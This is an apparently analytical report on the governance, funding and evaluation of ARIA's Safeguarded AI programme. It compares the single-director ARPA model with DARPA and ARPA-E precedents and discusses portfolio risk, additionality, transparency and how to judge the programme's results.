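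Azoulay and colleagues summarise a 2010 study in which Erica Fuchs used interviews with DARPA staff to examine how managers influence the direction of technology. A manager asks military officials what they need and scientists what might be possible, one at a time or in small workshops. The manager then funds several researchers who work on a common theme but may be rivals or strangers. The researchers present their results to each other every quarter, and the manager introduces people whose work might fit together. Fuchs calls this "embedded network governance", meaning the manager steers a field from inside it by changing who works with whom.

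Some quantitative evidence supports this account. In a study of researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Colatat found that those with DARPA money were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. A single choice by a manager can also matter a great deal. For the ARPANET contract, Robert Taylor chose a team that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman over the large contractor Raytheon because he thought the team was a better cultural fit. The network succeeded, but nobody can know what Raytheon would have built, and histories of the internet seldom mention managers who misjudged cultural fit.

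Dalrymple's quarterly meetings of mathematicians closely resemble this practice. But DARPA usually funds competing approaches to the same problem, and it can support a field for decades through successive managers. It had about 100 managers and $3bn a year when the National Academies compared it with ARPA-E, which had about 15 directors and $280m. ARIA is much closer in size to ARPA-E. A community that forms around an ARIA programme may need another funder after three or four years.

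Giving researchers the freedom to change direction can work too. Azoulay and two colleagues found in 2011 that scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, who may change direction as they like, published more high-impact papers than similarly qualified scientists whose government grants had fixed aims. Flexibility seems to help, but it is much less clear that the programme director, rather than the researchers, should have it.

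### Choosing the thesis

The ARPA-E statistics do not measure whether directors choose good programmes. Goldstein and Kearney's model gives each programme its own baseline, so a battery project is compared only with other battery projects. If the entire battery programme had been a mistake, the comparison would not have shown it, because all its projects would have suffered alike. Dalrymple's most important choice was the thesis, and the only evidence on decisions of that kind comes from descriptions and case histories.

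An ARPA-E director may spend up to 18 months of a three-year term designing a programme and presenting it to colleagues. Former directors told the National Academies that the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it. Dalrymple published his thesis about four months after he started, though he had been developing the ideas for years. ARIA's first directors all arrived together, so he had no experienced colleagues in the same job to argue with.

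The closest historical parallel is Strategic Computing, on which DARPA spent about $1bn between 1983 and 1993 trying to create machine intelligence. Alex Roland and Philip Shiman recount it in *Strategic Computing* (2002), using archives that DARPA opened to them. Like Dalrymple, its founders treated their goal as one problem made of connected parts. Better chips would go into new parallel computers, which would run AI software to control military systems. These included a driverless vehicle for the army, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

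The founders already disagreed about emphasis. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to advance the underlying technology, while the agency's director, Robert Cooper, wanted applications that would win support from Congress. Both left in 1985. Jacob Schwartz, who became head of the computing office in 1987, doubted that the AI of the time could deliver what its advocates promised. He cut AI funding and favoured parallel computers. By the early 1990s high-performance computing had largely replaced machine intelligence as the goal. The programme helped to advance parallel computing, but its parts were never combined as originally planned.

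Schwartz may well have been right about the AI of the 1980s, and a programme tied to its founders' plan might have wasted more. But the history suggests that ARPA-E's reassuring figures on changes of director may not apply to every programme. An ARPA-E battery project can succeed even if every other project in its programme fails. Where the parts depend on each other, a new manager who drops one changes the value of the rest. Safeguarded AI is more like Strategic Computing, because cancelling its Machine Learning area left the Tooling area without its intended user. Ammann has kept most of the mathematics, so the change has been much less severe than under Schwartz.

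DARPA designed its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, to try a broader range of approaches. The programme aimed to help people understand AI systems' decisions and judge when to trust them. Some teams tried to expose more of the reasoning inside neural networks, some built models that were easier to interpret from the start, and others inferred explanations by observing a system from outside. Psychologists studied what makes an explanation useful, and the teams tested their methods on users.

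David Gunning and Matt Turek, who managed the programme in turn, published a retrospective with two colleagues in 2021. They reported that users preferred systems that explained themselves, but that explanations improved performance only when a task was hard enough for people to need them. Complicated explanations could even hinder users. They found no method that suited every user and task. As insiders, they had reasons to judge the programme generously, which makes these qualifications more credible.

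The Explainable AI programme could learn this because its teams tried several methods and users could show that an explanation had failed to help. Safeguarded AI also funded many kinds of mathematics, but nearly all of it served one approach to safety. But a broad portfolio would not have protected Safeguarded AI from rapid change. Much of the Explainable AI work dealt with image classifiers and game-playing systems, and that programme ended a year before ChatGPT moved attention to language models.

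### Does guaranteed safe AI suit the model?

Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model suits research only in fields that have a clear mission with measurable goals, an early-stage technology, and obstacles that keep the market from developing that technology adequately.

Guaranteed safe AI has a clear mission, but only part of its progress is easy to measure. ARPA-E's grid storage programme required applicants to aim for a cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour, and the figure became an industry benchmark. Azoulay and colleagues contrast such targets with the American BRAIN Initiative, whose aim of transforming understanding of the human brain has no obvious unit of measurement. A model of a power grid can be tested against data, but there is no agreed way to measure how close a world model is to being reliable enough for safety. Progress on verified software is easier to measure. Ammann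 could, for example, set a target for the hours of expert work needed per 1,000 lines of proved code.

The second condition is that the technology is on the early part of its S-curve, where it exists but few people have explored it. An S-curve plots a technology's performance against the effort put into it. Progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again as the technology approaches its limits. The ARPA model is a poor fit for basic research, where nobody can yet define useful intermediate goals.

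Software verification easily meets this condition, since it works but has been too expensive for most uses. The world models in the first thesis are more doubtful, because mathematicians were still defining the language for writing them. When Ammann made cybersecurity the main application, she moved the programme to a steeper part of the curve. Results should come faster there, but other funders are also more likely to invest.

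New energy companies need large amounts of capital and must compete with established suppliers from their first day. AI safety faces a different obstacle, because much of the benefit of a safer system goes to people who never pay its developer. Open mathematical tools have the same problem, so the Tooling area meets the third condition well. The Machine Learning area did not, at least by late 2025, because AI companies were already paying for much of the progress it was meant to produce.

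DARPA also has an advantage that ARPA-E and ARIA lack, because the armed forces can buy what it develops. HACMS, for example, could put its verified software on a military helicopter. The economist David Mowery has argued that this single customer was essential to DARPA's success. Azoulay and colleagues disagree. They think DARPA's clear mission matters more, since the armed forces now buy only a small fraction of the world's computers and chips. Even so, an agency without a customer has to find users another way. ARPA-E gives each project an adviser on reaching the market, which young companies found helpful and established ones mostly did not. No British water company or grid operator has to install what Safeguarded AI produces.

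## Judging whether relying on one person's judgement was worth it

### How much money was at stake

According to ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2024–25* (2025), the agency approved £471m for its first seven programmes. Safeguarded AI's £59m was about an eighth of that total and slightly below the average of £67m per programme. It was also about 7% of ARIA's initial £800m, but that share understates the programme's relative size because ARIA began later than planned and had spent only about £192m by March 2026.

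| Compared with | Total | Safeguarded AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's initial allocation | £800m | 7% |
| ARIA's first seven programmes | £471m | 13% |
| ARIA's active research agreements in March 2026 | £514m | At most 11% |
| UKRI's yearly budget at the time of ARIA's creation | About £8bn | 0.2%, at about £17m a year |

The cancelled £18m award was 31% of the programme's budget but only about 2% of ARIA's initial allocation.

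Each director's share of ARIA is shrinking as the agency grows. ARIA had 15 programmes by March 2026, and its chair says the government increased its commitment to the agency in the 2025 Spending Review. Parliament authorised ARIA to spend £183.9m in 2025–26, more than six times the agency's financial target for the year before.

Safeguarded AI looks larger beside other British public funding for AI alignment. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15m from a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities. The Alignment Project funds many approaches, while Dalrymple's programme had almost four times as much money for one. ARIA also signed a collaboration agreement with the institute in July 2025.

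The UK put most of its public money for guaranteed safe AI behind one thesis, though its AI safety effort as a whole did not rely on one person. Dalrymple never controlled all of that money. The calls he completed had budgets of about £27m, a little under half the total, and Ammann has chosen how to use much of the rest. She shares his belief in proof, so the programme depends more on that belief than on either director.

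### One large bet or five small ones

This example uses invented figures to show what the choice depends on. Suppose ARIA can spend £59m on one programme with a 10% chance of producing benefits worth £2bn. The expected benefit is 0.10 × £2bn, or £200m. Alternatively, it can divide the money between five smaller programmes that try different approaches, each with a 5% chance of producing benefits worth £600m. Their combined expected benefit is 5 × 0.05 × £600m, or £150m.

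The single programme is better on average but has a 90% chance of failing. If the five small programmes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is 5%, although their expected benefit is still £150m.

Most real cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that all five programmes rely on one shared assumption, which is true with probability q, and that their results are otherwise independent. Each still has a 5% chance overall, so its chance of success if the assumption is true must be 0.05/q. The chance of at least one success is then

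q × (1 − (1 − 0.05/q)⁵)

| Probability that the shared assumption is true | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 23% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 5% | 5% |

Having several projects loses most of its protective value if they share a doubtful assumption, though sharing one that is probably true does little harm. Almost all of Dalrymple's 22 Theory awards relied on the same assumption about world models, so their number is a poor guide to how well he had spread the risk.

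The single programme does better in this example because it has twice the chance of success of a small one and more than three times the prize. Supporters of the ARPA model believe roughly this about a coherent vision, in which each part makes the others more valuable. The advantage disappears if the single programme's chance of success is 7.5% instead of 10%. Nobody can tell 7.5% from 10% before a programme starts, so an agency that prefers the single programme is trusting an estimate it cannot check.

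ARIA can take large risks within each programme because it runs so many. If 15 programmes each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 79%. That can be enough for a government that wants a scientific breakthrough in any field. But a new brain implant would not make up for a failure in AI safety, so a government that cares specifically about AI safety has to spread its risk within that field. The Alignment Project does some of this, at a quarter of the scale.

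### What the freedom to stop is worth

Now suppose the funder can stop programmes early. After spending a third of the money, it can recognise half of the programmes that will fail, and it never stops one that would have succeeded.

| | One programme | Five independent programmes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit | £200m | £150m |
| Full cost | £59m | £59m |
| Expected saving from stopping early | £18m | £19m |
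| Expected benefit minus cost | £159m | £110m |

For the single programme, the saving is 90% × 50% × two-thirds of £59m, or about £17.7m. For the five, it is 95% × 50% × the same amount, or about £18.7m. These are almost equal, so the freedom to stop is a reason to give somebody the authority to stop, but not to put all the money into one approach. That person could just as well be in charge of five competing approaches, as is often the case at DARPA.

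Moving money to a new use is better than returning it to the Treasury only if the new use returns more than £1 for every pound spent. On the invented figures, the single programme returns about £3.40 per pound. At that rate, the £18m moved from the Machine Learning area to Tooling would return about £61m. It would probably return less, because the best Tooling teams already had contracts.

An agency also needs to be free to leave money unspent, since public bodies that fear losing next year's budget tend to spend whatever they have. ARIA says it does not try to spend up to its limit, and in 2025–26 it spent £31.7m less than Parliament authorised. This freedom made it easier to cancel the £18m call, whoever was in charge.

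### What private money would have paid for

A successful result counts in ARIA's favour only if it would not have happened anyway, a condition economists call additionality. In the second thesis, Ammann repeats ARIA's own standard that a programme should pursue something "unlikely to be achieved without ARIA's intervention". If ARIA's teams have an 80% chance of producing a verified component, and a company would have had a 60% chance without them, ARIA has added only 20 percentage points to the chance of success.

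Dalrymple told ARIA (2025) that the cancelled Machine Learning area no longer met this standard, because AI companies were likely to develop many of the same capabilities anyway.

Private investors are now funding verified software too. *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe* (Dina, 2026) describes Sequent's method, which closely resembles ARIA's. Engineers write a safety rule in plain language, such as "no user can withdraw more than their balance". An AI tool called Alan searches for a proof that the code obeys the rule, and HOL4, a checker that contains no AI, accepts or rejects each step. Companies that build AI for formal mathematics, such as Harmonic and Axiom, have raised far more than Sequent.

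In 2021 Charles Cooper, Sequent's chief executive, accidentally introduced a flaw into the compiler for Vyper, a programming language used on the Ethereum blockchain. Two years later, attackers used the flaw to take more than $60m from the exchange Curve and other projects. Ramana Kumar, a former Google DeepMind safety researcher who had helped create a formally verified compiler, offered to help prove Vyper's compiler correct, and the two men turned this work into Sequent. Curve became its first paying customer. Alan has proved that no user of one type of Curve's deposit pools can take more than a set amount from the depositors, whatever the user does and in whatever order.

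The attack happened in July 2023, before Dalrymple had started work at ARIA, so the programme deserves little credit for the idea. Curve also has unusually strong reasons to pay for a proof. Its code controls money directly, a single flaw can cost tens of millions of dollars, and the exchange loses its depositors if it fails to protect them. By contrast, much of the harm from an attack on a water company would fall on households that cannot easily change supplier, so the company might wait for a regulator to act before it paid for a proof.

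ARIA's money therefore probably adds most where the benefits are spread widely or arrive late. The Theory projects are a good example, because no company could easily charge for a shared mathematical language. Universities might have funded some of the same mathematicians, but would have had no reason to make them agree on one language. The open-source platform is a less certain case. Verification companies will build their own tools, but they may not want competitors to use those tools or exchange models freely between them. Research on how the public should set acceptable levels of risk has few commercial customers, though charities and the AI Security Institute might have paid for some of it.

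In cybersecurity, how much ARIA's funding adds depends on which software components it pays to verify. It adds little if a bank or an AI company was about to verify the same code itself, and much more if the code is widely used but nobody feels responsible for it. ARIA also adds something by requiring teams to publish their specifications and proofs, which a company could otherwise keep private.

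ARIA could test this with records it already holds. Some teams received money to plan the Machine Learning organisation and then lost the chance to compete for the £18m. If they found other backers and did similar work, the award would have added little. If they broke up and nobody else did the work, it might have added more than Dalrymple thought. ARIA could make the same comparison for rejected applicants in every call, but outsiders cannot because they do not know who applied.

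### What ARIA publishes, and who checks it

Every quarter ARIA publishes its planned calls, new agreements and payments above £25,000. For each new agreement, it gives the supplier, value, length and usually the programme.

Changes to existing agreements are harder to follow. The list of amendments includes only those worth more than 50% of the agreement's original value, and it doesn't show which programme a research agreement belongs to. This matters for Safeguarded AI because ARIA moved the £18m into Tooling without a new open call. Between April and June 2026, ARIA added £8.6m to agreements with four organisations that work on Tooling.

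| Organisation | Added | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | £5.7m | £6.5m |
| Ink & Switch | £1.7m | £4.9m |
| Topos Research | £0.9m | £1.9m |
| Topos Institute | £0.4m | £1.0m |

These amendments may account for nearly half of the £18m. Of the amended agreements, only Ink & Switch's has an original value that clearly matches one of the large platform contracts from summer 2025. Hash's was originally worth about £0.8m, so it is separate from the company's £3.0m contract. Galois, an American formal methods company, received another £3.2m and a 26-month extension, so its work may continue beyond 2027 and belong to another programme. Obsidian Systems holds the largest platform contract, at £4.0m, and could have received almost £2m more without appearing in the list. ARIA probably extended the work of existing teams, but an outsider cannot trace the whole £18m.

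The Comptroller and Auditor General, who heads the National Audit Office, certified that ARIA's accounts for 2025–26 are true and fair and that ARIA spent the money for the purposes Parliament intended, but that opinion doesn't require judging whether a programme was a good idea. The accounts record £20,492 of "fruitless payments", an official term for spending that brings no benefit, but a failed experiment doesn't count if the researchers did the work they were paid for. The National Audit Office also carries out value-for-money studies, which would be more useful for judging the single programme director model.

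An outside firm, Forvis Mazars, does ARIA's internal audits. It issued four reports that year, on diversity among job applicants, data governance, programme monitoring, and partnerships, and gave its highest rating to the controls for monitoring programmes. None of the reports covered how ARIA selects programmes, although ARIA had just named "programme selection and challenge" as one of its top strategic risks. ARIA now reviews every year whether each programme is still relevant, but it does not appear to publish the results.

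Ministers can ask ARIA to explain itself but have little power over who runs it. They appointed the first chief executive, but the chair proposes later ones, and the Secretary of State can refuse consent only on grounds of national security.

Parliament has taken more interest in where ARIA's money goes than in its scientific bets. In May 2026, the government was asked in a parliamentary question how it had assessed ARIA's funding of companies outside the UK and how it expected the UK to benefit. The responsible minister replied that more than 80% of ARIA's funding goes to teams based in the UK, and that money sent abroad comes with conditions, such as setting up British operations (Narayan, 2026, *Advanced Research and Invention Agency*). He did not describe an assessment of the benefits.

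His figure agrees with ARIA's accounts, in which 14.6% of research funding by value went abroad in 2025–26. But that is an average for the whole agency. In this programme, three American organisations, Obsidian Systems, Ink & Switch and the Topos Institute, won almost two-thirds of the money in the five large platform contracts. This is a sensible use of the money if they are the best teams in a small field. The tools will be open to British users, though the benefit to the UK is less direct than the minister's answer suggests.

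The House of Lords Science and Technology Committee returned to the subject on 8 September 2026. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Fisher, under pressure from peers, said the benefits of working with American organisations outweighed the risks. She also said that keeping science companies in the UK was not ARIA's responsibility alone. Parliament can reasonably ask about these issues, but the answers do not show whether a programme director has chosen a good thesis.

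### The case for secrecy and the case against it

ARIA does not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption saves work for a small agency and may make people more honest. An outside reviewer is more likely to call a famous scientist's proposal weak if nobody can request the review, and a director is more likely to admit doubts about an £18m call. Applicants also need to know that rivals will not see their unpublished ideas. A red-team report could help attackers if ARIA released it before the blue team had fixed the flaws.

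Most of these concerns could be addressed without a complete exemption. The Act already lets public bodies withhold trade secrets and information whose release would harm security or commercial interests. A body like ARIA may also refuse a request if finding the information would take more than 18 hours. If ARIA received 50 requests a year, spending the full 18 hours on each search would take 900 hours, or about half of one full-time job. Deciding what to withhold would take more time, but an agency that spends £152m a year could manage the work. DARPA, the model for ARIA, has to answer requests under the American equivalent.

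Secrecy also had little to do with the speed of the cancellation. Dalrymple, Rowstron and Gur could decide quickly because few people had to agree, and any request for the records would have come after the decision. The argument that secrecy helps people speak honestly is stronger, since Rowstron might have hesitated to suggest an immediate stop if he had expected a journalist to read the minutes. But ARIA itself published his remark two months later, with no obvious harm.

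ARIA asked the questions in that interview, chose what to include, and left out the date of the decision and the number of teams affected. The interview was unusually open for a funder, but it also shows that an agency that decides what to disclose can omit what critics most need to know without saying anything false.

The ARPA model strengthens the case for disclosure because one director's recommendation carries so much weight. Without a record of how the director reached that recommendation, nobody can repeat the research on ARPA-E that compared directors' choices with reviewers' scores.

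ARIA could publish useful information about each call a year after it closes without naming any losing applicant:

- the number of applicants;
- how often the director chose a lower-scoring proposal over a higher-scoring one;
- how often a conflict of interest led the director to withdraw;
- why any project ended early;
- what the yearly review concluded about the programme.

A competent agency has all of this on file. Publishing it would take a few days of work per call and wouldn't delay any decisions. ARIA says it wants to justify the trust placed in it as it grows, and publishing this information would be one way to do so.

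### Results so far

Most of the programme's visible results are still mathematical papers, early software and funded teams. In April 2026, two funded researchers, Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, published a paper on combining Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function is a proof tool that works like a measure of energy. If it always falls as a system runs, the system settles into a stable state. Combining these functions could let engineers prove that each part of a power grid is stable and then join the proofs, instead of analysing the whole grid at once.

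The second thesis also lists CatColab, a Topos Institute tool for building formal models collaboratively. Funded researchers did some of the other work on its reading list before they received their awards, including a 2021 paper on learned certificates by Alessandro Abate, Mirco Giacobbe and colleagues. This earlier work supports the choice of researchers, but the programme did not produce it.

The full definition of the shared language was due in September 2026, but ARIA still described it as forthcoming that month. The cybersecurity teams started too recently to have established much.

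ARIA's own measures of success for 2025–26 mostly concern activity. ARIA set out to open the first calls for seven new programmes and opened eight, and it answered 96% of Creators' quarterly reports within 30 working days. These results are signs of a well-run office, but they do not show whether the research worked.

### What an outsider could check at the end of 2027

In the second thesis, Ammann describes progress along two axes. Scope is the range of systems the methods can handle, from simple programs to machines that interact with an uncertain physical world. Scale is how close a verified product comes to real use, from toy examples and isolated theorems, through verified components and then whole systems, to software that people maintain while its surroundings change and attackers test it. Ammann sets no target on either axis, but an outsider can still use them to grade the results.

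| Question | Weak result | Strong result |
|---|---|---|
| Did the mathematicians agree on one language? | Separate papers by separate teams | A published definition that a working tool uses to connect models from different fields |
| Do other people use the toolkit? | Only teams with ARIA money use it | Unfunded developers build on it and help to maintain it in 2028 |
| Did proof become cheaper? | Savings on small examples | Less than a tenth of the 1.3 person-years that seL4 took per 1,000 lines, on code of similar difficulty |
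| Do the components withstand attack? | ARIA publishes a few successes | ARIA publishes every red-team result, including failures, once the flaws are repaired |
| Does anyone rely on them? | Demonstrations | Operators run them in live systems and update the proofs when the code changes |
| Did the methods reach the physical world? | Verified software only | A proven ceiling on the probability of harm from a physical controller, with evidence that its world model is accurate |

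The last row is closest to Dalrymple's original promise. A programme that scored well on every row except this one would be a useful investment in secure software, but it would leave his central idea mostly untested. Ammann wants applications that could eventually be worth hundreds of millions of pounds a year, so even one widely used component might repay the £59m.

Some of these results will come after the programme ends. ARIA planned a joint £10m call with Scaling Trust, with agreements due to start in December 2026 and last an estimated 48 months. If the call goes ahead on those terms, some of the work could run until the end of 2030, three years after Safeguarded AI is due to close. ARIA should say in advance which results belong to which programme. Otherwise the people running either programme could take credit for the successes and attribute the failures to the other programme.

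Even a complete set of results would reveal little about the judgement of the person who chose the thesis, unless the programme succeeded. Suppose that a good director's programmes succeed 10% of the time and a poor director's 2% of the time, and that ARIA initially thinks its director is equally likely to be either. One failure would lower the probability that the director is good only from 50% to 48%, while one success would raise it to 83%.

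Forecasts would provide evidence sooner. Each year, a director could publish probabilities for a few specific events, such as an ordinary AI model passing a set of proof tasks, a team delivering on time, or a company installing a component. Anyone could score each forecast by squaring the difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and a lower average is better. With six forecasts a year from each of 15 programmes, ARIA would have 270 after three years. If Dalrymple had published such forecasts in 2024, the scores would probably have revealed that he was underestimating AI progress before he opened the £18m call.
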